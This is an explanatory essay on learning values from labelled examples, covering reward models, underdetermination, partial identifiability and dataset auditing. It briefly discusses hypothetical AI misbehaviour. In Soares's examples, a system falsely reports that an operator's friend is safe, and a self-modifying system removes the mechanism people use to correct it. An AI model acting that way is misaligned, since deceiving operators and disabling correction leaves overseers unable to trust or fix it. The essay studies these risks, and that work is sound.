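# Learning values from labelled examples: can a system pick up distinctions its data never shows?

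## Learning values from labelled examples, and what the labels can miss

Value learning means building a system that can learn from data what people want and act on it. The data is often a set of labelled examples, which may be outcomes or answers that people have rated good or bad, or pairs that they have ranked. A learning algorithm finds a pattern in the labels and applies it to unlabelled cases. Developers of language models routinely use this method, and researchers have discussed it for a quarter of a century as a way to give very capable machines acceptable goals. However, several patterns can fit every label and still give different results for a new case. The labels then don't determine how the system will treat that case, and adding more labels does not always fix the problem.

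### Why learn values instead of writing them down

Instead of learning values from examples, a system could be given a list of rules. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rejected this approach early. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and objected that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply. He worried that a machine would look for loopholes in its laws as a clever lawyer might. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he added that translation programs that learned from large samples of real language had overtaken those built on hand-written rules, and he thought the same might hold for human values. He also acknowledged that learning values this way is circular, because it takes a powerful AI to learn human values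 accurately, and a powerful AI needs those values to behave ethically.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, compares learning values to recognising cats. He observes that writing a formal criterion for recognising a cat in a video is difficult if not impossible, but that engineers can build a trainable recogniser and show it cats. A system might learn values in the same indirect way. Values are also hard to specify directly. For example, an instruction to cure a patient's cancer without harming the patient does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping other people as test subjects. The paper sets out open problems and reports no experiments. A conference workshop on ethics for AI accepted a revised version in 2016, according to MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New report*.

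Hibbard had already sketched such a system in 2001. In the first stage of his proposal, fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. In the second, engineers build the finished recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its basic emotions, so that human happiness reinforces the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

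A cat recogniser sorts images, but a value learner has to sort outcomes, meaning states of the world as the system represents them. This creates an extra difficulty, because the representation can change. Soares imagines programmers who want a system to produce diamond and who label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, its new model may contain no "carbon atoms" for the labels to refer to.

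### From labels to a score

The step from labelled cases to a rule for unlabelled ones is induction. In current practice the rule usually takes the form of a reward model, a model that developers train on human ratings or rankings to score outcomes or answers. Write r(A) for the score of outcome A. If people supplied ratings, training pushes r(A) towards the rating they gave. If they ranked pairs, the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

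P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the rankings people gave as probable as possible. Because the formula treats every ranking as a matter of chance, it can account for labellers who disagree or make occasional mistakes, but not for a mistake that all labellers make every time.

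A score affects the world only when something acts on it. Optimisation means searching for the action or outcome that scores highest under the learned values. Hibbard's second machine would optimise the verdicts of his first. Nothing limits such a search to outcomes like those that people labelled, so it can end in extreme results.

### Happy people and figures that mimic them

In Soares's central example, every label in the training set is correct. Real cases of happy human beings have high ratings, and real cases of pointless suffering have low ones. The designers don't think to include low-rated examples of lifelike mechanical figures that imitate happiness, because the point seems too obvious to need a label. The simplest generalisation may then be that human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are of great value, and a system acting on it may build the figures. Soares calls this oversight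 entirely plausible and wonders how many other points are so obvious to people that nobody would label them.

Two features describe the example exactly. Let S be 1 if an outcome shows signs of happiness and 0 if it does not. Let M be 1 if it contains a happy mind and 0 if it does not. S equals M in every training case. The table gives three candidate rules, which are ways of valuing outcomes that fit all the labels collected so far.

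| Outcome | S | M | Label | Score under rule S | Score under rule M | Score under rule S × M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person who shows it | 1 | 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suffering person who shows it | 0 | 0 | bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifelike figure that mimics happiness | 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy person who shows no sign of it | 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three rules score the happy person one point above the suffering one, so under the formula for ranked pairs each gives a probability of 0.73 that people will prefer the happy person. A thousand more comparisons of this sort would count for or against all three rules equally. This is underdetermination, which means that the data fits more than one candidate rule. The mimicking figure is a separating case for rules S and M, because they score it differently. A single "bad" label on the figure would eliminate rule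 S but leave both M and S × M, which score a happy person differently if that person's face shows nothing, perhaps because of paralysis.

Real outcomes have many more than two features, and the number of surviving rules grows far faster than the number of features. In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at the institute that later became MIRI, considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into positive and negative. Each label rules out half of the remaining ways, so a learner with no prior preference among them would need a label for every possible image to settle on one.

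Actual learners manage with far fewer examples because they have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. A preference for the simplest rule is the classic example. Without some bias, a learner could not extend its labels to new cases, so engineers cannot solve the problem by removing the bias. The bias causes trouble when it favours a different rule from the one the labellers had in mind. In Soares's example, too, "human-shaped thing that proclaims happiness" is the simplest rule only for a learner that can represent outward signs more easily than minds.

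Soares illustrates the danger with an old parable in which researchers train a classifier to tell woods that hide a tank from empty woods. It does very well on photographs they held back from training but fails on new ones. The original photographs of tanks and of empty woods had been taken on different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and the classifier had learned to detect brightness.

No one has documented the event. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings, finds no primary source for any of them, and notes that they disagree on almost every detail, including the decade, the army and the weather. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose 1992 article Soares cites, call the story a legend, and in their version the tanks appear on the sunny day. The story most likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the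 audience that a network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, though nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

The essay also mentions a better-documented case than the parable, published by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019. On the same collection of photographs, an older type of image classifier identified horses by copyright watermarks, while a convolutional neural network, a design with a built-in bias towards edges and shapes, identified them by the right parts of the picture. Both learners were given photographs with horses and watermarks, but their inductive biases led them to different rules. A shortcut in the data is therefore a real hazard, though a learner won't necessarily use it.

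The parable does illustrate a real problem with testing. The held-back photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so they could not expose the error. Soares argues that the same problem applies to values, because designers who overlook an important dimension when they assemble the training set are likely to overlook it again when they build the test.

### Three ways a distinction can be absent

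A distinction here is a difference between cases that matters to people, such as the difference between having a mind and only seeming to. Labels can fail to convey a distinction for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes two features always vary together, as S and M do, or tanks and weather. The labels then show that at least one of the features matters, because outcomes with both get good ratings and outcomes with neither get bad ones, but they don't show which. The labellers know how they would rate a mimicking figure, and including even one in the training set would help the learner considerably, but someone has to think of including it.

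In other situations a whole kind of case never occurs, so a feature people would care about never varies. Yudkowsky imagines a system that learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece, and asks what it could conclude about Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so considerations about it did not affect anyone's labels and, in his phrase, "cast no shadow on the training data". A learner cannot tell from such data that the feature matters. The labellers may not have a settled opinion either, since Yudkowsky expects people to work out many borderline cases only when they meet them, by moral argument. Soares would like a learner to notice dimensions its data gives no information about and ask its operators about them, though choosing the right questions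 is itself a hard problem.

The last possibility is that the cases do occur but the labellers cannot tell them apart. Soares describes an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, and the operator believes the report, the operator may well rate the betrayal higher. Soares was writing about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from observed behaviour, and he argued that people care about the state of the world as well as what they observe of it.

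The same thing can happen with S and M. Suppose some figures in the training set mimic happiness so well that labellers take them for people and rate them good. Rule M now conflicts with the labels, and rule S fits them all. The labels are then evidence for the wrong rule, rather than neutral between the two as they are when features merely vary together, and every further label from the same people adds to that evidence. Hibbard's 2001 article contains a small instance of the risk. He expected people to know that a machine is conscious "based on our emotional connection with it", which amounts to using S to judge M.

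### Knowing a distinction and valuing by it

A natural objection is that an intelligent system would surely see the difference between a person and a puppet. Hibbard raised it when Yudkowsky suggested, in a draft book chapter, that the 2001 design might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

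In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2006) granted that the machine could tell human smiles from molecular smileys. But classifying them also requires deciding which differences count, and the pictures don't contain that decision. He described a small training set with three smiles as positive examples and assorted dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative ones, followed by a later batch that includes both human smiles and molecular smileys. A rule that counts the smileys as positive and a rule that counts them as negative both fit every training label. The tank photographs are ambiguous in the same way. The researchers could have used the same pictures and labels to train a detector of cloudy days, and then a network that learned to find tanks would have failed.

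Yudkowsky also claimed that a planet-sized network trained on the same photographs would have made the same mistake, but his argument does not establish this. It shows that the labels fit more than one rule and that the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A larger or differently trained learner may have a different bias. A weaker version of Hibbard's objection therefore keeps some force, because a system that already represents minds at least has rule M among its candidates, though training may not select it.

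In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded that the AI would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy. He still regarded the smiley-face charge as mistaken, and he called it moot given the flaw he had accepted. Soares writes in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged the flaw of the mimicking figures, but that is not the error Hibbard conceded.

Soares separates knowledge from motivation more sharply than either of them. He writes that a machine clever enough to work out what its makers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly", and compares it to people who learn about evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who understand this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They still act on the desires they have. Similarly, a system may predict accurately that its operators would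 object to the mimicking figures while the ratings that drive its actions still follow S.

Accurate knowledge can even make matters worse. Soares considers a system that rates the figures highly and can modify itself. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to produce fewer figures. That outcome is worse by its current ratings, so it may rate removing the mechanism people use to correct it as the best available action.

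## Working out which distinctions the labels leave open

A developer can often find out before training which questions a dataset will leave unanswered. To do this, the developer writes down a family of possible scoring rules, works out which ones predict the same labels, and checks whether those rules disagree about anything the finished system must decide. The example of happy people and lifelike figures is small enough to work through by hand.

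### A calculation with two weights

Suppose the score of an outcome is a weighted sum of its two features:

r = w_S·S + w_M·M

As before, S marks signs of happiness and M marks a happy mind. The weights (w_S, w_M) are unknown. Rule S corresponds to the weights (1, 0) and rule M to (0, 1).

Every training pair compares a happy person who shows it, with a score of w_S + w_M, to a suffering person, with a score of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the happy person with probability σ(w_S + w_M). With unlimited pairs, we could learn this probability exactly. If it is 88%, the weights add up to 2. But the weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and even (5, −3) all add up to 2, so they all predict 88%.

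With a prior over the weights, we can measure how much doubt remains. If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, then the sum of the weights and their difference, d = w_M − w_S, are independent, and each has variance 2. The labels fix the sum at 2 but carry no information about d. Since w_M = (2 + d)/2, the posterior for w_M after unlimited data is normal with mean 1 and variance 1/2. Zero is 1.41 standard deviations below that mean, so there is still about an 8% probability that the weight on minds is negative.

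A mimicking figure scores w_S, which equals 2 − w_M, so it outscores a real happy person exactly when w_M is negative. The learner should assign that a probability of 8%. The probability that the figure outscores a happy person who shows no sign of happiness is 50%, the same as before any labels were collected.

More data of the same kind changes none of these numbers. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two rules by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each new label, and two rules with the same sum always give the same probability. This is partial identifiability, meaning that the data can't single out one rule however much of the same kind people collect. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about two physical theories with identical predictions, whose relative probability no observation can change. The difference doesn't matter for prediction,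 but it can matter a great deal for values, because a system may act on them in situations where the remaining rules disagree. In this example, a new kind of comparison would settle the question, since unlimited rankings of happy people against figures would reveal w_M.

The 8% figure also depends on which features the developer lists. The family above doesn't include rule S × M. Including it adds a third term, w_SM·S·M, and the labels then fix only the sum of three weights. With the same kind of prior, w_M has mean 2/3 and variance 2/3, and the chance that it is negative rises to about 21%. A feature that nobody lists doesn't enter the calculation, so the method measures doubt only about distinctions someone has already thought of.

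The procedure is much the same with more features. For each compared pair, we subtract one item's features from the other's. A change to the weights can't be detected from the labels if it leaves every pair's score difference the same. In the example, the subtraction always gives (1, 1) or its negative, so raising w_M by one and lowering w_S by one can't be detected. All such changes form the null space of the matrix of differences, which can be found with standard linear algebra.

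### When the ambiguity is harmless

Some uses don't require the missing information. A system that only ranks people who openly show how they feel needs the sum of the weights, and every remaining candidate produces the same ranking. A system that could also build figures needs the value of w_M.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a general theory. It represents a source of data as a function f. Given a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, f returns the data that unlimited collection would produce if R were the true reward. The learner cannot distinguish two reward functions R₁ and R₂ when f(R₁) = f(R₂), so each source divides all possible reward functions into groups whose members produce the same data. Enough data identifies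 the right group, and the learner's inductive bias determines which member of that group it picks. In the two-weight example, each group is a line of weights with the same sum.

The intended use of a reward function R can be written as a second function, g, where g(R) might be the best plan of action under R. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because every reward function left in the group then leads to the same result. If the condition fails, a cautious system may still find an action that is acceptable under every reward function in the group, but the data alone won't identify the best action.

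The same comparison puts sources of data in order of ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does. Processing the data cannot remove its ambiguity. Some sources are incomparable, because each distinguishes reward functions that the other does not, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. They add that most common sources seem to have similar ambiguities in any one environment, so mixing demonstrations with rankings may help less than developers hope. Data from several different environments looks more promising.

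### What demonstrations and rankings leave open

Their results apply to an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Each action may lead to any of several next states, with known probabilities. Each transition earns a reward, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory is a complete course of behaviour, a fragment is part of a trajectory, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards. The table shows what remains open when the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how people produced it.

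| Source of data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfect demonstrator | Every reward function that makes the same actions best |
| Actions of a demonstrator who errs less often when more is at stake | Shaping, and redistribution among the possible results of an action |
| Noisy rankings of all possible fragments | Only the rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy rankings of complete trajectories | Shaping that shifts all returns equally, and rewards of transitions the agent can never reach |
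| Error-free rankings of all possible fragments | At least the overall scale, and in some environments nearly everything except the order and sign of rewards |

A perfect demonstrator reveals which actions are best but not by how much. The demonstrations put almost no constraint on rewards in states the demonstrator never visits, except that those rewards can't be so high that the demonstrator should have gone there. Imperfect demonstrators are more informative if they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, because the frequency of each mistake then shows how much reward it loses.

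The reward can still vary in two ways. One is shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so the return changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state. The best actions stay the same, so shaping is harmless when the aim is to find good actions.

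Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes can do more damage. Suppose an action is equally likely to produce a happy person or a figure that mimics one. Its expected reward is 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for the person and 0 for the figure, or the reverse. Demonstrations in this environment cannot distinguish the two reward functions, and a system will choose equally well with either. If the system later works in an environment where it can choose which to make, the reward function that favors figures will lead it to make figures.

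Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, then for any expected reward, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem covers any source whose data a learner could compute from the long-run values of actions, which includes all the demonstrations in the table. It requires that rewards can vary with the state an action leads to, because redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and the action.

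The rows on rankings show that noisy rankings reveal more than error-free ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people make fewer errors when the gap between two items' scores is larger, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. A labeller who never errs gives the same answer whether the gap is small or large. Suppose three outcomes score 0, 1 and 1.5 under one reward function and 0, 1 and 10 under another. Error-free rankings are identical for both. But a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes is worth 0.75 under the first and 5 under the second, so the toss is better than a guaranteed middle outcome only under the second. The order alone is therefore not enough for planning when actions have uncertain results. Rankings of gambles would reveal the sizes of the gaps, up to an overall scale.

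Ranked fragments leave almost nothing open in the table, but the theorem assumes that people rank every possible fragment many times, including fragments in which figures appear. Real datasets contain only a small selection of the possible fragments, so using ranked fragments does not by itself solve the problem of the mimicking figure. The figures are missing because of poor coverage, which a developer has to check separately from the kind of data.

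### Separating values from errors

So far we have assumed that the learner has a correct model of how people's values produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as unrealistic, because a full account of that relationship would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from some random noise. But people often value the near future in ways that the standard models exclude, for example, and a learner with the wrong model may mistake this habit for a value.

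Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that when a system learns a person's values and errors together, a preference for simple explanations does not, in general, separate them. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Even an observer who knows π completely, and so could predict the person's action in every situation, cannot determine R, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into π.

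Three of the pairs that fit are absurd. In the first, the person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward. In the second, the person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds. In the third, the person wants only to avoid doing what they do, and always chooses the worst available action.

A preference for simplicity does not rule out these absurd explanations, because they are very simple. The complexity of an object here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short instruction, "apply p to R", turns the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour into π, and another short instruction turns π into any of the absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair. The constant depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a reasonable language in which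 such elementary instructions are short.

A similar argument applies to the correct explanation, in which a planner p with reward function R produces the observed behaviour π. Let −p be a reversed planner that treats any reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed planner with the opposite reward function produces the same behaviour. Someone who eats chocolate every day may like chocolate and be good at getting it, or dislike it and be equally bad at avoiding it. The two descriptions differ in length by about two minus signs, so simplicity gives little reason to choose between a person's values and the exact opposite.

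Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they argue for this separately from the proof. A reasonable pair has to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. These observations make it plausible that the reasonable pair is complex, but they don't establish that it is more complex than the behaviour it explains, because the shortest program that generates human behaviour might itself work through human goals and limitations. The reversed pair would still be nearly as short, but even a small difference in length could matter. If each extra bit halves the prior probability,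 a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times more probable than the other. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two is shorter, and no observation of behaviour would change the ratio.

The theorem applies to labelled examples because giving a label is also behaviour. If labellers rate convincing figures as good, they may value outward signs or may be mistaken, and the ratings fit both explanations.

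Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. The Bradley–Terry formula is already one such assumption. It assumes that people choose the better item more often than the worse one, which rules out the reversed planner. It also attributes every departure from the true scores to chance, which is a much stronger claim about people.

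### How well the compared items connect

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a reward model learns from ranked pairs when the Bradley–Terry formula may be wrong. A set of comparisons determines how often people prefer one item to another, for the pairs that actually occur. Scores can reproduce those frequencies exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt were produced independently. When no scores reproduce the frequencies, training converges on the scores whose predictions come closest, and more data doesn't remove the remaining error. The paper's practical warning sign is a dataset whose makers produced each good answer by editing the bad one.

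When the formula holds, two quantities govern how well a system can learn from a limited dataset. The margin is the difference between the true scores of two items, and a large margin makes their order easy to learn. Connectivity measures how much the training comparisons restrict the scores that the system will later need. For any two candidate scoring functions, we can divide their average squared disagreement about the training pairs by the variance of their disagreement over the test cases. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. The bound on the error in the learned score differences is inversely proportional to connectivity.

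For scores that are weighted sums of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the compared pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. In the example with S and M, that direction is the exchange of w_S for w_M, which doesn't affect the training comparisons, so connectivity is zero. If 1% of the training pairs instead compare a happy person with a mimicking figure, and the tests use all four outcomes in the earlier table equally often, connectivity rises to about 0.02. With 10% of such pairs, it is about 0.19, and the bound on the error is roughly ten times smaller than with 1%. Connectivity therefore also measures near-gaps, where a dataset contains the right comparisons but very few of them.

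Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on four public preference datasets. They trained one reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Each reward model was a linear scoring layer on the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model whose own parameters stayed fixed. They then tested all four reward models on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. A separate reward model had relabelled these comparisons.

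| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, and their comparisons only weakly constrain the scores of general answers. SHP gave better results despite having the smallest margin, which fits the theory. But there are only four datasets, and connectivity does not fully predict their order, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity and still slightly outperforms HH-RLHF. The test also measures agreement with another reward model instead of with people. In experiments on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true scores, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

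### When labellers miss the difference

A dataset can include comparisons that involve a distinction and still carry almost no information about it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates pairs that are hard to rank because the items are about equally good from pairs that are hard to rank because the important difference is difficult to notice. Labellers can split almost evenly on either kind, and the Bradley–Terry formula represents both as a small difference in value. If labellers can barely tell a happy person from a good imitation, their votes may split evenly even though they would care a great deal if they knew which was which.

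Xing replaces the usual formula with

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(η + β·Δ),

where Δ is the difference in value that people would see after careful thought. The number β measures how much of that difference gets through to the label, and η represents habits such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format. All three can vary from pair to pair. If β and η are both zero, the label is a fair coin toss and carries no information about Δ. For small β, the number of labels needed to find out which item is better grows as 1/(βΔ)². To keep the chance of error below 5%, a learner needs at least 324 labels when β·Δ is 0.1, and at least 32,400 when it is 0.01.

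Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw in C is obvious beside B but hard to see beside A. The majority is right about every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A, however much data there is, because B beats C so often.

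A developer can detect some of these distortions. If a single score explains the rankings, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C. In the example, the first two are about 0.4 and 2, but the third is about 0.4 instead of 2.4. Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single score could represent about 4.2% of the variation, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008), although it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The practical loss is tiny, and inattention is only one possible cause, because the votes combine many people and many prompts.

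Passing the test doesn't mean the scores are right. If everyone favours concise answers by the same amount in every comparison, the log-odds still add up perfectly, and the reward model learns conciseness as part of the value. Xing proves that without some restriction on β and η, any set of values fits any set of votes. This is similar to the problem of separating a person's values from their planner, and solving it also requires an assumption or a different kind of measurement.

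Response times are one candidate for such a measurement. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The experiment involved angles, not values, and the differences were visible. It does not show that response times would reveal a difference that labellers never notice, since labellers might take as long over it as over a real tie.

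### A checklist for auditing a dataset

1. Write down what the system will decide, where it will operate, and which distinctions those decisions depend on. Ask people who did not assemble the dataset to add to the list.
2. Record these features for a sample of the compared items, and subtract them within each pair. Look for features that never vary and for features that always vary together.
3. For each gap, write down two rules that fit all the labels and disagree about a new case. If both lead to the same decisions in the intended use, leave the gap alone. Otherwise, collect a different kind of comparison, because more of the same will not help.
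4. Check for near-gaps as well. Compute connectivity against the cases the system will face in use, and treat a low value as a warning.
5. State the assumption that links labels to values, and list the systematic mistakes that it would count as values.
6. Find out how the pairs came about, especially whether someone edited one answer to make the other, and test whether the log-odds add up.
7. Take a sample of the pairs with nearly even votes and have people judge them again with more time and information. If the votes shift, the original labels were hiding a difference that people care about.

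## Predicting how a learner fills the gap

An audit can show that two rules fit every label, but not which one training will produce. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, which can lead it to a distinction that none of its examples contained or to a rule that nobody intended.

### Why every learner needs an assumption

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1955) gave the classic demonstration that examples alone don't favour one prediction over another. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

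Goodman argued that we cannot rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Whether a word's definition has to mention a time depends on the vocabulary we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem the odd word to them. Goodman proposed instead that people rightly rely on "green" because they have used it in many past predictions, while nobody has a record of predicting with "grue".

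This solution rules out artificial rules, such as "happy minds are good until the system's launch date and bad afterwards". It doesn't help much in choosing between rules S and M. "Shows signs of happiness" and "has a happy mind" are both ordinary ideas people have long used, so their history gives no clear reason to prefer either.

David Wolpert (1996) proved a version of a related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Suppose there are finitely many cases, each either good or bad, and a learner has seen correct labels for some of them. If we average over every possible way of labelling the remaining cases, giving each way equal weight, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right. This is because for any labelling that makes an unseen case good, there is another that makes it bad and agrees everywhere else, so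 a guess that is right under one is wrong under the other.

In the example with S and M, two of the four outcomes have no label, so there are four ways to label them. A learner that adopts rule S gets both right under one labelling, both wrong under another, and one right under each of the other two, for an average of one right out of two. A learner that adopts rule M or tosses a coin has the same average.

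The result depends on the equal weights. If some ways of valuing outcomes are more common among people than others, a learner with a bias towards the common ones will do better than chance. The theorem therefore implies that a learner can still beat chance on unseen cases, but only if its bias suits the problem.

### When missing examples are evidence

A learner can infer a surprising amount from examples if it assumes, plausibly, that they are a random sample of the true category. Every common kind of member should then turn up eventually, so a kind that never does probably doesn't belong. For example, a child who learns the word "dog" from someone pointing at dogs can infer that a common kind of animal that is never pointed at probably isn't a dog.

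The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). If a category h has |h| equally likely members, the probability of drawing any particular sequence of n examples from it is (1/|h|)^n. When two categories both contain all the examples, the examples are therefore more probable under the smaller one, and by Bayes' rule each new example shifts the odds further towards it. Tenenbaum and Griffiths called this the size principle.

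A game from Tenenbaum's experiments shows how strong the effect can be. Someone has a hidden rule about the numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 as random examples that satisfy it. All four are even, but people tend to guess that the rule is "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers and only six powers of two from 2 upwards, so the four examples are (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, times more likely under the narrower rule.

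Now suppose that designers draw their positive examples at random from the things they value, and that a learner compares rule S with the narrower rule S × M. If a share f of smiling things lack minds, the narrow rule covers a share 1 − f of what rule S covers. If all n positive examples have minds, the odds in favour of the narrow rule grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^n.

| Share of smiling things that lack minds (f) | Positive examples (n) | Factor in favour of S × M |
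|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 690 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | any number | 1 |

In the top row, ten examples are almost enough to settle the question, even though the learner has never seen a mindless smiling thing or a label for one. This answers the worry that a system can't learn a distinction its data never shows.

The bottom row, however, is the situation that Soares described. The mimicking figures don't exist yet, and will exist only if the system builds them. Until then, rule S and rule S × M cover exactly the same things, so no number of examples will distinguish them. Designers find their examples in the world or in their own imaginations, and neither source gives a random sample of all the possible things they would value. That is a problem for any attempt to rescue the argument by counting possible things instead of actual ones, even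 though a great many mindless smiling things are possible.

The argument also depends on how developers collect the examples. They often gather outcomes first and then ask people to label them. In that case the choice of outcomes doesn't depend on what people value, both rules predict the labels equally well, and the factor is 1 whatever f is. Tenenbaum and Griffiths called this weak sampling, as opposed to the strong sampling that the size principle requires. The Bradley–Terry formula fits weak sampling, because it gives the probability of a ranking given the pair. Ordinary training on ranked pairs therefore doesn't treat missing examples as evidence, and if the resulting reward model favours the narrower rule, the cause is something else.

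Even when the size principle applies, it can exclude cases that people care about. Suppose 10% of happy people show no sign of happiness at any given moment, and all 50 positive examples do show it. The same calculation then favours S × M over M by a factor of about 190, and the learner concludes that the happiness of a paralysed person has no value. The designers may have left such people out only because their happiness is hard to photograph. A learner that treats every absence as meaningful can't distinguish that kind of omission from a deliberate exclusion.

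### Whether children learn morality this way

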